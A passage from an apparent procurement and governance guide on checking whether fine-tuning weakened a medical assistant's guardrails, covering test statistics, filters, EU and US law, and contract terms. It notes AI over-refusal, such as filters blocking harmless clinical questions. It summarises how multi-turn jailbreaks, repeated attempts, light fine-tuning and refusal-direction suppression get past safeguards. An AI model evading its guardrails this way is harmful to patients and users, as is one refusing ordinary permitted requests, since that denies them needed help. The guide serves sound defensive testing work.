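Results for individual categories need particular caution. SORRY-Bench has only ten requests in each category, so a model could pass all ten and have a true failure rate of up to about 26% in that category. Li's medical benchmark has 110 in each, which lowers the limit to 2.7% for a model that passes them all. A team worried about overdoses should therefore add more requests on that subject instead of relying on a good overall score.

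The same arithmetic applies to checking the judge. In the example, it labelled 945 of the 1,000 answers safe. If reviewers read 100 of these and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 3%. The judge would then have missed about 28 unsafe answers, roughly half as many as the 55 it flagged.

### From test results to patients' messages

Suppose the health service receives 50 high-risk messages a month, such as messages about overdoses or suicidal thoughts. If the models gave unsafe replies at exactly the same rates as in the test, the starting model would write about 1 a month and the fine-tuned model about 4.5. These figures are easier for a board to understand than a test statistic, but there are several reasons to treat them cautiously.

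Patients' messages differ from the requests in a benchmark. The test requests are deliberately harmful, while someone who mentions an overdose usually needs help. A model could refuse all the poisoning requests and still fail to tell a frightened patient to call an ambulance. Real messages may also contain spelling mistakes, leave out details or describe several problems at once.

The number of unsafe replies to expect also depends on the mix of subjects. If 250 of the test requests were medical and produced 40 of the 45 unsafe answers, the fine-tuned model's rate on medical requests would be 16%. At that rate, 50 medical messages a month would lead to about 8 unsafe replies. The true number could be much lower if the medical test requests were harder than real messages.

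In this case, a member of staff also reads every draft, so fewer unsafe replies should reach patients than the model writes. The number staff catch depends on how carefully they read when most drafts are fine. The service can get a better estimate by taking a sample of old high-risk messages that the supplier did not use for training, removing personal details, running both models on them, and asking clinicians to label the drafts.

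### Harmless requests, long conversations and other languages

The same test should include harmless requests that sound dangerous, to measure over-refusal. XSTest, a widely used benchmark, has 250 of these alongside 200 harmful requests that resemble them. The health service could add its own, such as a parent asking how much paracetamol is too much for a child. Reviewers should check whether the answer is useful, since a model can give an unhelpful answer without refusing outright.

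A safety score can improve while the product gets worse. In Afrasyab's study of the cautious prompt, the judge counted a model as safe if it declined to give a diagnosis, even when the case contained enough information for one. On 330 such cases, the share of correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3% with the prompt. The share fell by only 2 percentage points for GPT-5.5, but from 75% to 17% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A single judge scored the diagnoses, so the exact figures may be off, but a drop that large would matter to any clinic.

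Most benchmarks send each request on its own, but chatbot users can keep talking. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a report by the technology company Cisco, tested eight open-weight models with single messages and conversations designed to get around refusals. On average, the attacks succeeded 13.1% of the time with single messages and 64.2% of the time with conversations. Qwen3-32B failed slightly less often than Gemma-3-1B on single messages (12.7% compared with 15.3%) but much more often in conversations (86.2% compared with 25.9%).

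Cisco sells this kind of testing, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their judge model may have produced both false positives and false negatives. The attacks were also far more persistent than an ordinary patient's follow-up questions. Even so, the reversal between Qwen and Gemma shows why a good result on single messages isn't enough for a product that holds conversations.

Conversations are harder to compare fairly because the two models will give different replies, and the user's next message may no longer make sense. A simple solution is to write the user's messages in advance, send the same ones to both models, and label the whole conversation unsafe if any reply is unsafe. If the health service's assistant can see earlier messages, its tests should include conversations in which a patient writes back several times, even though it drafts one reply at a time.

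The team should run the test in every language that users write in. Fine-tuning can make a model less safe in one language and safer in another, as Hawkins and colleagues found with English and Hindi. Both Canadian studies used only English, so their results don't show how fine-tuning affects safety in other languages. A fluent speaker should check the translated requests, because a clumsy translation may turn a dangerous question into a harmless or meaningless one.

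The judge also needs checking in each language. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compared several judges with reference labels on Chinese requests and answers. After the researchers reworded the requests, disagreement with the reference labels rose in 45 of 49 combinations of judge and category. Other models helped produce the reference labels, and experts checked samples, so some of the disagreements may come from errors in the labels. The team could check the judge directly against a few dozen answers labelled by people in each language.

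### Testing with external filters on and off

A product with external filters needs two tests, one with the filters off and one with them on. Li and colleagues put their medical requests to several models with and without filters that screened the requests. These are some of the unsafe response rates:

| Model | No filter | Llama Guard 3 (1 billion weights) | OpenAI's moderation filter |
|---|---|---|---|
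| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.7% | 0.1% | 18.5% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 61.8% | 0.1% | 34.0% |

The three models look equally safe with Llama Guard switched on, and only the test without a filter shows how different they are. The health service especially needs the unfiltered result because its supplier can switch the filters off remotely.

The team should also run the harmless requests with the filters on. In Li's main results, Llama Guard blocked 74 of 1,000 harmless clinical questions (the paper's appendix gives 64). One blocked question was about treating breathing distress in palliative care. OpenAI's filter blocked only 2 but caught just 46% of the harmful requests. The choice between these filters depends on whether blocking harmless requests or missing harmful ones would do more damage.

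Blocking a request can leave the user without help. Without a filter, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 96.2 out of 100 for safe and useful guidance. With the Llama Guard filter, it scored 1.3, because the filter replaced the model's careful refusals with a bare rejection.

Customers who use a provider's fixed model may be unable to turn off its filters. In that case, they can test only the complete product, and should record the result as applying to the product, not the model.

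### After a model passes

A good result on ordinary test requests is weak evidence about a determined attacker. Even without any special skill, an attacker can send a request again and again. If a model answers a particular request unsafely with probability q each time, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If q, the chance that a single attempt gets past the guardrails, is 2%, then fifty independent attempts have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Skilled attackers can also rewrite the request after each refusal, and someone who has the weights can train the refusals away, so that risk needs a separate tampering test. These risks may be minor for an internal tool with known users, but they matter for a public chatbot.

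The result also applies only to the product as tested, so the team should store it with the file's fingerprint, the versions of the prompt and filters, the requests, and the judge's settings. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a later change in the rate comes from the model or the test.

Testers also learn little about kinds of request they leave out. On Li's medical benchmark, xAI's Grok 4.3 gave unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, or about 96 in total. About 83 of them came from a single category, requests about chemical and biological weapons presented as medical questions. Without that category, the rate would have been about 1.3%, and Grok would have looked safer than the starting model in the health service's test.

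## What laws and standards require when a model is fine-tuned

A before-and-after test costs money, and a supplier may not want to run one. None of the main EU or US rules gives the buyer of an ordinary fine-tuned model a right to see the results of such a test. Most of these rules apply to very large models or sensitive uses, and the documents they require usually go to regulators or to other companies in the supply chain. A governance team therefore has to get most of what it needs through its contract with the supplier.

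### Models and systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and has separate rules for models and systems. A general-purpose model, such as the 8-billion-weight model inside the health service's assistant, can do many kinds of task. The assistant, with its interface, system prompt and filters, is a system. Whoever develops a model or system and puts it on the market under their own name is its provider. An organisation that uses a system in its work is a deployer and has far fewer duties than a provider.

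The duties of general-purpose model providers began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must give companies that build on their models a description of the intended tasks and acceptable uses, the technical specifications, and the type and origin of the data.

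This information would help complete a lineage record, but the supplier that builds the assistant is entitled to it, not the health service that buys it. The Commission's list also doesn't include the results of refusal tests. Providers of free and open-source models don't have to supply these documents unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Publishing the weights isn't enough to qualify for this exemption, because a licence that forbids commercial use, for example, rules it out.

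### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Under the EU AI Act, a supplier that fine-tunes somebody else's model could become the provider of a new one. The Act doesn't specify when this happens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat the supplier as a provider only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is fine-tuning that uses more than a third as much computing as the original model's training.

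A common estimate of training computing is 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens. For an 8-billion-weight model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the calculation goes:

- original training: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations
- the Commission's line: a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³ operations
- fine-tuning on 15 million tokens: 6 × 8 billion × 15 million = 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations

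The health service's supplier would process about 15 million tokens if its 9,000 messages and replies averaged 550 tokens and the software went through them three times. That is about a millionth of the computing used to train the original model. The supplier would need to process 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

If a supplier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission substitutes a third of 10²³ operations for most models and a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk. Even the lower figure is about 46,000 times the computing the supplier used.

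The line applies only to outsiders. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that any further training by the original provider, or on its behalf, counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. Fine-tuning services fall between these two cases. The Commission would decide them individually, and who controls the weights may be an important factor.

The European Commission gives several reasons for the threshold. It expects a modification of this size to change a model enough that regulators and other companies need new documents. That much training would probably also involve a lot of new data, which matters for the Act's copyright rules. If the original model posed systemic risk, its provider couldn't reasonably have foreseen what such a large modification would do. Setting the threshold as a fraction rather than a fixed amount treats small and large models alike, since the same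 training data takes more computing on a larger model. The Commission accepts that few modifications now reach the threshold and describes it as mainly forward-looking. In the FAQ, it also says it wants to spare most developers an excessive burden.

These are reasonable grounds for limiting paperwork, but the amount of computing used to modify a model isn't a good measure of whether it has lost its guardrails. Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed the guardrails of GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on only ten examples. Suppressing a model's refusal direction requires no further training, so it doesn't count towards the computing threshold, however unsafe the model becomes.

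Hacker and Holweg make a similar objection in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, citing evidence that a little fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment. They consider treating every fine-tuned model as substantially modified unless tests show otherwise, but think this would be too hard on small companies. They propose keeping the one-third line and adding a short review of the likely consequences. A supplier below the line would still become a provider if the review found a major new risk, for example because the training data contained hate speech.

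The proposal would catch some dangerous changes that the Commission's test misses. However, the review would depend on someone predicting the damage, and the published experiments show that this is hard when the data looks harmless. The health service's letters, for example, would probably pass the review.

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, an outside study for the Commission's research centre, suggests comparing the models' behaviour directly. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, would score both versions on several broad abilities and add up the differences:

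d = Σ |Cᵢ(before) − Cᵢ(after)|

Here Cᵢ is the model's score on ability i. This is closer to a before-and-after test, but it measures abilities rather than guardrails. A medical model that kept all its knowledge and lost all its refusals would have a d of zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's tendencies can change while its abilities stay the same, but they leave measuring tendencies to later work.

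Lowering the line at which a fine-tuner becomes a provider wouldn't give customers safety tests either. The new provider would have to document only its own modification, including any evaluation results, and show the technical file to the authorities on request. Only providers of models with systemic risk must test them for dangerous behaviour. So a supplier's claim that its fine-tuned 8-billion-weight model "complies with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models" may be true just because the supplier has almost no duties under those rules.

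The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. The Commission will base its enforcement on them in the meantime.

### When changes to a high-risk system shift duties

Whether the Act's stricter rules apply depends on what a system is for. High-risk systems include those used for recruitment, emergency patient triage and some purposes in education, as well as many medical devices. Before putting such a system on the market, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks it against requirements such as risk management, accuracy and human oversight.

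Another organisation takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. A modification is substantial if the original assessment didn't foresee it and it either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the intended purpose. If fine-tuning substantially modifies a high-risk system, the system needs a new assessment, but the law doesn't prescribe a list of harmful requests to test or a maximum rate of unsafe responses.

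*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), written for the think tank CERRE, considers a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer then feeds it staff records to judge promotions and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos, this is probably a substantial modification. It is less clear whether just retraining the system on the past year's applications would count, even though this could change how well the system treats different groups. That depends largely on whether the original assessment covered such updates, so a provider has some choice over how many later changes will need a new assessment.

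Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no way to calculate in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will appear soon. So even if a plan approved in advance allows a supplier to retrain a model, someone still has to test how the retraining changed its behaviour.

Schnurr also describes a hospital where one system estimates patients' surgical risk and another uses those estimates to decide when to raise an alarm. A planned update to the first system could make the alarms less reliable, even though nobody had changed the second. The update might not count as a substantial modification of either system. If a fine-tuned model passes its output to other software, the team should therefore test the model and that software together.

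An organisation can also take on legal duties without changing a model's weights. Hacker and Holweg think that an HR department becomes the provider of a high-risk system as soon as it screens a few candidates with ChatGPT, even if staff check the results. Schnurr is less sure about cases where staff use a chatbot to summarise CVs but rank the candidates themselves. He warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. CERRE's corporate members, including Apple and Microsoft, supported or contributed to the series in which his paper appeared, but the uncertainty he describes is real. The health service should be careful if staff start using their drafting assistant to decide which patients need emergency care.

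*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) suggests that a deployer might adapt a model with prompts instead of fine-tuning, so it can argue that it hasn't substantially modified the system under these rules. This would often help preserve the guardrails, since a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, but the product would still need testing.

### Which dates apply

The rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't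 change.

Under the same regulation, when a company takes over a provider's duties, the original provider must give it adequate technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failures, and allow access for testing where relevant. The original provider can avoid these obligations by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so a supplier should look for such a statement before building on another company's product.

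Providers of high-risk systems must also have written agreements with the companies that supply their models and other components. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. The developer of an open-weight model probably could not sign an agreement with everyone who downloads it. Authorities will be able to fine companies that break either rule.

In May 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). Schnurr wrote in June that the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

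One new rule, which has applied since 2 December 2026, deals directly with guardrails. It bans AI systems built to generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. Under the regulation, safeguards such as refusal training and output filters should demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A company that fine-tunes an image model and markets the result would therefore be unwise to rely on tests of the original model. The rule matters much less for a text-only assistant.

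### Liability for a fine-tuned model

A supplier can be liable for harm even if it isn't a provider under the AI Act. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that substantially modifies a general-purpose model should count as the manufacturer of the modified product.

They also recommend that the original developer test the base model and that the company adapting it test the adapted model in the setting where it will be used. If the base model is still available, investigators can give both versions the request that led to a harmful answer. A good answer from the base model suggests that the adaptation was at fault. The health service's supplier so has its own reason to keep the base model, though the comparison could equally count against the supplier.

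### US rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. As Chae and colleagues note, it mainly concerns models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 140 times as many as were used for the model in the example. Operations the developer uses for later fine-tuning count towards the total. Developers of such models must publish a report when they release a new one or a substantially modified version, and the largest developers must include their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't require a test of a small model that a supplier has fine-tuned on hospital letters.

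Federal procurement rules bind government agencies directly and suppliers through their contracts. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to assess its likely effects. The test applies to the system an agency plans to use, so it should cover a fine-tuned version. A second memorandum, on purchasing, covers contract terms such as notice of new AI features. In December 2025, the budget office added rules for buying language models, but they cover accuracy and political neutrality, not refusals. These memoranda give a private hospital no rights, although it could copy the approach.

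The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices get some changes authorised in advance. Under the FDA's final guidance of December 2024, the maker submits a plan that describes the intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application, as long as each one passes the agreed tests. This is the closest US equivalent to compulsory testing after fine-tuning, but it covers only software that legally counts as a medical device, and the tests usually concern clinical performance. If the FDA regulated the health service's assistant, the plan would need to cover refusals and emergency advice explicitly.

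### Voluntary guidance and standards

NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (2024) recommends that organisations record how they have adapted a pretrained model. It also notes that access to the unadapted model helps show which behaviour came from the adaptation. This supports testing a model before and after fine-tuning, but the guidance is voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires it.

The UK AI Security Institute researches and tests advanced models and publishes free testing software called Inspect. The Institute isn't a regulator and doesn't certify products. If a supplier says it used Inspect, the team still needs to know which requests the supplier ran and on which version of the model.

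ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. Certified organisations must assess risks and effects on people at planned intervals and when they propose significant changes. An outside auditor checks the organisation's procedures, so a certificate may show that it has a process for reviewing fine-tuned models, but not that a particular model refuses harmful requests. The standard sets no pass mark for such refusals.

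### Terms to put in the contract

Documents that developers publish with a model are a poor substitute for a contract with the supplier. Chae and colleagues explain that acceptable use policies generally can't be enforced unless binding terms include them, and that US courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. They found that 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models had permissive open-source licences, which allow few restrictions on use. These licences usually also offer the model "as is", with no promise about how it will behave.

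Back in 2024, Stanford HAI recommended telling customers that guardrails may not survive fine-tuning. The rules above don't generally require suppliers to do so, so a contract should state that the developer's safety results don't cover the fine-tuned model. It should also include these terms:

| Need | Nearest legal right | Term for the health service's contract |
|---|---|---|
| Test evidence | EU assessment of a substantially modified high-risk system, once those rules apply | The supplier tests the starting model and the exact installed version before each release, and provides the results and the answers |
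| Notice of changes | Notice terms in some US federal contracts | The supplier gives 30 days' written notice before changing the weights, adapter, compression, system prompt or filters |
| Outside testing | Access for a company that takes over an EU provider's duties | A tester chosen by the service may test both models, with the filters on and off |
| Withdrawal | Regulators' powers to restrict or recall some products | The service may stop using the assistant immediately, without penalty, if it fails an agreed test or changes without notice |

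The contract's definition of a change needs the most care. A supplier could honestly believe that compressing a model or updating a filter doesn't create a "new version", so the contract should list these changes explicitly. It should also let the supplier fix an urgent safety problem without waiting 30 days, as long as the supplier tells the service at once and tests the result afterwards.

An outside tester needs permission to send harmful requests, since a provider's usage rules might otherwise forbid them. If another company hosts the supplier's model, the supplier also needs that company's permission and should get it before signing. The contract can protect trade secrets by requiring the tester to keep the weights and prompts confidential, but the health service must be free to see the full results and share them with its regulator.

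The right to withdraw is of little use if the service can't answer patients without the assistant. The supplier should therefore keep the last approved version ready to reinstall, along with its prompt and filters, and the service should make sure staff can still write replies themselves. If a provider hosts the model, the old version may no longer exist, so staff may have to take over until the service approves a replacement.

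## What a governance team can request, and how to read the replies

A contract can entitle a governance team to test results, but the team still has to ask for the right ones and notice when a reply doesn't answer the question. Several organisations have published question lists for AI buyers since 2025. In *Questions to ask AI suppliers* (2026), the Australian government tells buyers to look for "evidence of testing, not just assurances" and suggests they ask whether they can test changes before the supplier applies them. GovRAMP's *Asking Your Providers About AI* (2026), a guide for US public bodies, covers notice of model changes and whether a customer can return to an earlier version.

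Neither list has a question about whether fine-tuning weakened the model's guardrails. A supplier could answer every question on both lists honestly without revealing that the model had lost most of its refusals.

Suppliers may also send a completed standard form, such as the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026). This is a self-assessment, so the team learns what the supplier thinks of its own work. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025) is more informative because it requires suppliers to state what evidence supports their yes-or-no answers.

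For almost any reply, it helps to ask whether the supplier could have written the same thing if the guardrails were gone. "Our assistant is built on a leading safety-trained model" would be true even of a product that refuses nothing. A supplier would have to run a test before it could honestly write "the installed model gave 45 unsafe answers to 500 requests, and the starting model gave 10."

### Ten requests in order of priority

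The order matters when a supplier has time for only a few answers. Without the lineage record, the team can't tell which model the other replies describe. The before-and-after results are the most direct evidence about the guardrails, and most of the later requests help the team decide how far to trust those results.

| Request | Reason | Good reply | Evasive reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The lineage record | A test result applies only to the model that the supplier tested | Exact versions, every later change, file fingerprints, and "unknown" where the supplier doesn't know | "It's based on a leading open model" |
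| 2. A plain description of the training data | Harmless data can still weaken refusals | Where the data came from, how many examples, what the supplier removed, some typical examples, and how many of the questions the starting model refused | "High-quality proprietary data" |
| 3. Before-and-after results on identical requests | Only a comparison reveals whether the installed model is less safe than the starting model | Counts for both models, the test settings, and how many answers became unsafe or became safe | The developer's published scores, or a score for one model |
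| 4. Results by subject, by language and for long conversations | A good average can hide a serious weakness | The number of requests and failures in each group, with the worst answers | "Strong performance in all areas" |
| 5. Over-refusal results | A model can look safe by refusing too much | Both models' answers to the same harmless but sensitive questions | "We always put safety first" |
| 6. Human checks of the judge model | A judge's mistakes can create or hide a difference | The judge's name, its definition of "unsafe", and how many of its "safe" and "unsafe" labels people checked | "An advanced AI evaluator scored the answers" |
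| 7. The number of training runs tested | Two runs on the same data can differ in safety | How many runs the supplier tested, the range of results, and which version it installed | "These results are representative" |
| 8. Results with external filters off | Filters can hide the loss of trained-in guardrails | Results with the filters on and off | "Customers never use it without filters" |
| 9. Who can alter the weights | One unreported change can make the test out of date | Named roles and companies, who approves a change, and how the customer would find out | "Only authorised staff have access" |
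| 10. The retesting policy | Models change after approval | Which changes lead to a new test, which tests the supplier repeats, and when the customer sees the results | "We monitor quality continuously" |

Some of these evasive replies may be true. For example, customers may never use the model without its filters, but the team still needs to know what happens if a filter misses something or someone switches it off.

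A supplier that writes "we haven't tested long conversations" is often more helpful than one that replies with a confident generality, because the team knows what is missing and can ask when it will be tested. The safety card that Chae and colleagues propose has a space for whatever the developer did not test, and a team can put the same heading in its own request. An evasive reply may come from someone who doesn't know the answer. GovRAMP recommends talking to an engineer who knows how the product works rather than a sales contact.

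### What to look for in a reply

A specific figure can still mislead if the supplier gives nothing to compare it with. Chae and colleagues give "Refuses 95% of direct requests, provides alternative" as an example of a good entry for their card. This is much more informative than a warning that the model might produce harmful content. But if the starting model refused 99%, the fine-tuned model fails to refuse five times as many requests.

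The same researchers warn about "safetywashing", in which an organisation looks safe because it publishes formal measures that do little to make its product safer. A supplier can do this unintentionally by sending a large number of documents. GovRAMP suggests asking for documents the supplier may already have, such as a model card or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so that it needn't fill in another form. But neither document has to include a test of the fine-tuned model. The team can accept the documents and repeat its request for before-and-after results.

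For a fuller account of training data, a team could look at *SafeMed-R1* (Ding, Bian and colleagues, 2026). The researchers name their starting model, Qwen3-32B, and say that 160 physicians from 14 specialties reviewed its medical training examples. The physicians kept 311,088 of 362,130 examples, and the researchers recorded the scores and edits for each one. The researchers also reported about 3% to 5% less unsafe behaviour from the finished model than from the starting model on adversarial requests.

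The developers ran the tests behind that last result themselves, and "3% to 5% less" could mean percentage points or a share of the original rate, so a buyer should ask for both models' counts. Few suppliers can afford 160 physicians, but a small company can still explain where its examples came from, what it removed and who read a sample.

When a supplier trains on the customer's own archive, the team can read some of the examples itself. It may also be able to influence the training. One question in the Open Contracting Partnership's *Key questions to ask*, a list for public buyers, is whether the buyer will have input into how the supplier fine-tunes the model. The health service could ask the supplier to leave out letters with outdated advice.

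A team should ask for the worst answers as well as the average result. In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 690 medical scenarios and scored each answer from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 but scored 0 on at least one scenario. GPT-5 averaged about the same, 0.979, but never scored below 0.53. A single failure in 690 is weak evidence of how often a model fails, but a clinician should read the failed answer because the average doesn't show what went wrong.

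GPT-5 was also the judge in that study, so it scored its own answers. Human reviewers then checked about 760 answers, or 10% of the total. They made most of their corrections in safety-critical cases such as suicidal thoughts and chest pain, partly because they checked every high-risk scenario but only a sample of the routine ones. The judge tended to overrate sympathetic answers that left out a necessary safety step.

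This is a particular danger for the health service, whose assistant was trained on courteous letters to patients. A draft could sound kind but omit the advice to call an ambulance for chest pain. If the supplier says people checked the judge, the team should ask whether those people were clinicians and whether they read answers the judge had passed.

If a supplier finds it odd that a customer wants results with the filters off, the team can point out that this is ordinary testing practice. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends testing an application as a whole and then with individual components removed, because a correct final answer can hide a fault inside the application.

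A team can just as reasonably request a separate result for each language. IMDA (2026) also ran a red-teaming challenge in which participants tried to make simulated applications leak private data in English and several regional languages, and it observed that applications may behave inconsistently across languages. The challenge tested for data leaks rather than answers to harmful requests, but the nine-language study by Hawkins and colleagues found similar inconsistency in refusals.

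The number of training runs affects how to read a safety score. Suppose a supplier trains ten versions, tests them all on the same 200 requests and installs the one with the fewest unsafe answers. Choosing a safer version is sensible, but its score is probably a little too good, because the best scorer usually had some luck. The supplier should test the chosen version again on requests that weren't used to choose it. A supplier that trained only one version should say so.

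### Matching the requests to the stakes

Sending all ten requests for every minor tool would waste the supplier's time and the team's. Dalhousie University's *Responsible AI by Design*, a lecture on procurement, recommends starting with a light set of requirements and switching to the full set when a system affects people's safety or rights. IMDA also recommends more testing where the risks are higher. For fine-tuned models, a sensible scale would be:

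| Use | Requests to the supplier | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting internal documents, such as minutes or newsletters | The lineage record, before-and-after results and retesting policy | Staff compare both models' answers to 50 requests |
| Giving advice to patients or the public, directly or through staff | All ten | Staff compare answers to 50 requests for each main subject and language |
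| Any use where a failure could cause serious harm | All ten | Staff compare answers, and an outside tester examines the product |

The health service's assistant doesn't belong in the top row, even though a member of staff reads every draft, because the drafts become medical advice once somebody sends them. Human review can also become less careful as people learn to trust an AI system. Workshop participants noted this risk during the second phase of a programme in which the MHRA, the UK's medicines and medical devices regulator, works with makers of medical AI (*AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report*, 2026). The team should send all ten requests and arrange an outside test of how the assistant handles overdoses and suicidal thoughts.

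A tool can also become riskier without any single large change. Participants in one MHRA workshop considered a weight-loss product whose features each carried fairly low risk. Together, the features, which included long-term memory and advice tailored to a patient's condition, made the product seem more like a medical device than a wellness app. If staff start using a newsletter tool to answer questions from the public, the team should send the remaining requests.

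### What a supplier can reasonably refuse

No supplier can honestly guarantee that a model will never give an unsafe answer. Even to show that unsafe answers are rarer than 1 in 10,000, a supplier would need about 30,000 test requests without a failure. Roughly 10,000 requests would be too few, although IMDA suggests that this number would be enough to detect such a rate with 99.99% confidence. A model that fails on average once in 10,000 requests would get through a test of that size without a failure more than a third of the time.

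The team can reasonably ask for a promise about what happens after a failure, such as how quickly the supplier will report it, fix it and test the repair. If a sales contact guarantees perfect safety, the team has reason to ask to speak with the supplier's engineer.

A supplier can also refuse to hand over hazardous test material, because the answers to requests about weapons or poisons may contain usable instructions. The team can ask instead for the number of requests and failures in each category, and for examples with the dangerous details removed. A qualified outside tester can read the full answers under controlled conditions. A contract that entitles the service to see every answer should make an exception for this material.

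The supplier shouldn't apply that exception to ordinary failures. If the assistant wrote a careless reply to a patient who had taken too many tablets, the service's clinicians need to read all of it.

No one can prove that an open-weight model's guardrails are impossible to remove. In the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, Saad Hossain, who led the TamperBench study, says that today's defences don't appear strong enough to guarantee that a released model will stay safe when anyone can modify it. A supplier that admits this gives a better reply than one that calls its model tamper-proof. A more useful question for the team to ask is who can access the copy on the team's own server, because the supplier can answer it.

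Hossain also argues that public bodies need to use evidence to assess and buy models more rigorously. A team can do this and still leave impossible requests off its list, since a supplier who receives several of them may start treating the whole list as a formality.

### Comparing fifty answers

The team can run one useful test with very little technical help. Staff who know the work write 50 realistic requests, put them to both models and read the answers side by side. IMDA recommends involving subject experts and using at least 30 to 50 test prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Fifty is therefore enough for a first look at patients' messages about medicines, but not for everything a health service does.

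The test could go like this:

1. Two or three members of staff write the requests from experience, without copying anyone's personal details. They include urgent messages, worrying messages that turn out to be harmless, and a few requests that the model should refuse.
2. Before seeing any answers, they write down what each one must contain or avoid. For a message about chest pain, for example, the draft must tell the patient to get emergency help.
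3. An IT colleague or the supplier runs all 50 requests on both models, with the same system prompt and the filters off, and labels the answers A and B. The order changes at random from one request to the next.
4. Two readers mark every answer separately, without knowing which model wrote it. They then discuss any disagreements.
5. Someone reveals which model wrote each answer, counts the failures and keeps the full set for the next test.

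At three minutes a pair, the reading takes each person about two and a half hours. The readers should also have a colleague send the ten most worrying requests several more times, since a model can answer the same request well once and badly later.

Even if a model passes all 50, its true failure rate on such requests could still be nearly 6%. The exercise is much better at catching serious damage than at confirming that there is none. A model with a 9% failure rate would fail at least once in 50 requests about 99% of the time, while one with a 2% failure rate would do so only about 64% of the time.

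The test also depends on what the staff think to ask. A nurse will probably write better messages about medicines than an engineer would, but may not think of the ways a hostile user could approach the model, so the supplier's larger test still matters.

If the starting model is no longer available, staff can still read the installed model's answers to find dangerous drafts, but they can't learn whether the model became less safe.

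### Using an outside tester

A supplier chooses which tests to run and has an interest in the result. An outside tester can reduce both problems if it tests the right thing. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot that began in Singapore in February 2025 and matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications came from ten industries, including healthcare and banking.

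According to the AI Verify Foundation, the pilot required the tester to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application. The tester had to test the application, not just the underlying model, and do technical testing instead of checking the organisation's procedures. A governance team could copy these requirements, which would exclude a developer's own safety report and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

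The testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check for harmful content in applications used by people outside the organisation. They mostly wrote tests for the particular use and often also searched for unusual failures. For a patient-facing product, this suggests asking the tester to use both a published set of harmful requests and one written with the service's clinicians.

Some evidence suggests that examining products closely turns up faults. In the second phase of the UK regulator's programme, the company Tortus tested its product, which writes notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The MHRA reports that about 39% of real notes contained material outside the product's intended purpose when guardrails were off, and 20% still did when they were on. Because the product is meant to record a consultation, such material could include a suggested diagnosis that nobody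 had made.

Tortus also found that a guardrail meant to stop people manipulating the system with hostile instructions worked in virtual tests but had no significant effect in real use, where users weren't trying to do that. Another guardrail, which removed invented content, worked in both. A supplier could send truthful results for a filter that does almost nothing for the customer's users, so the team should ask what kind of requests the supplier tested it with.

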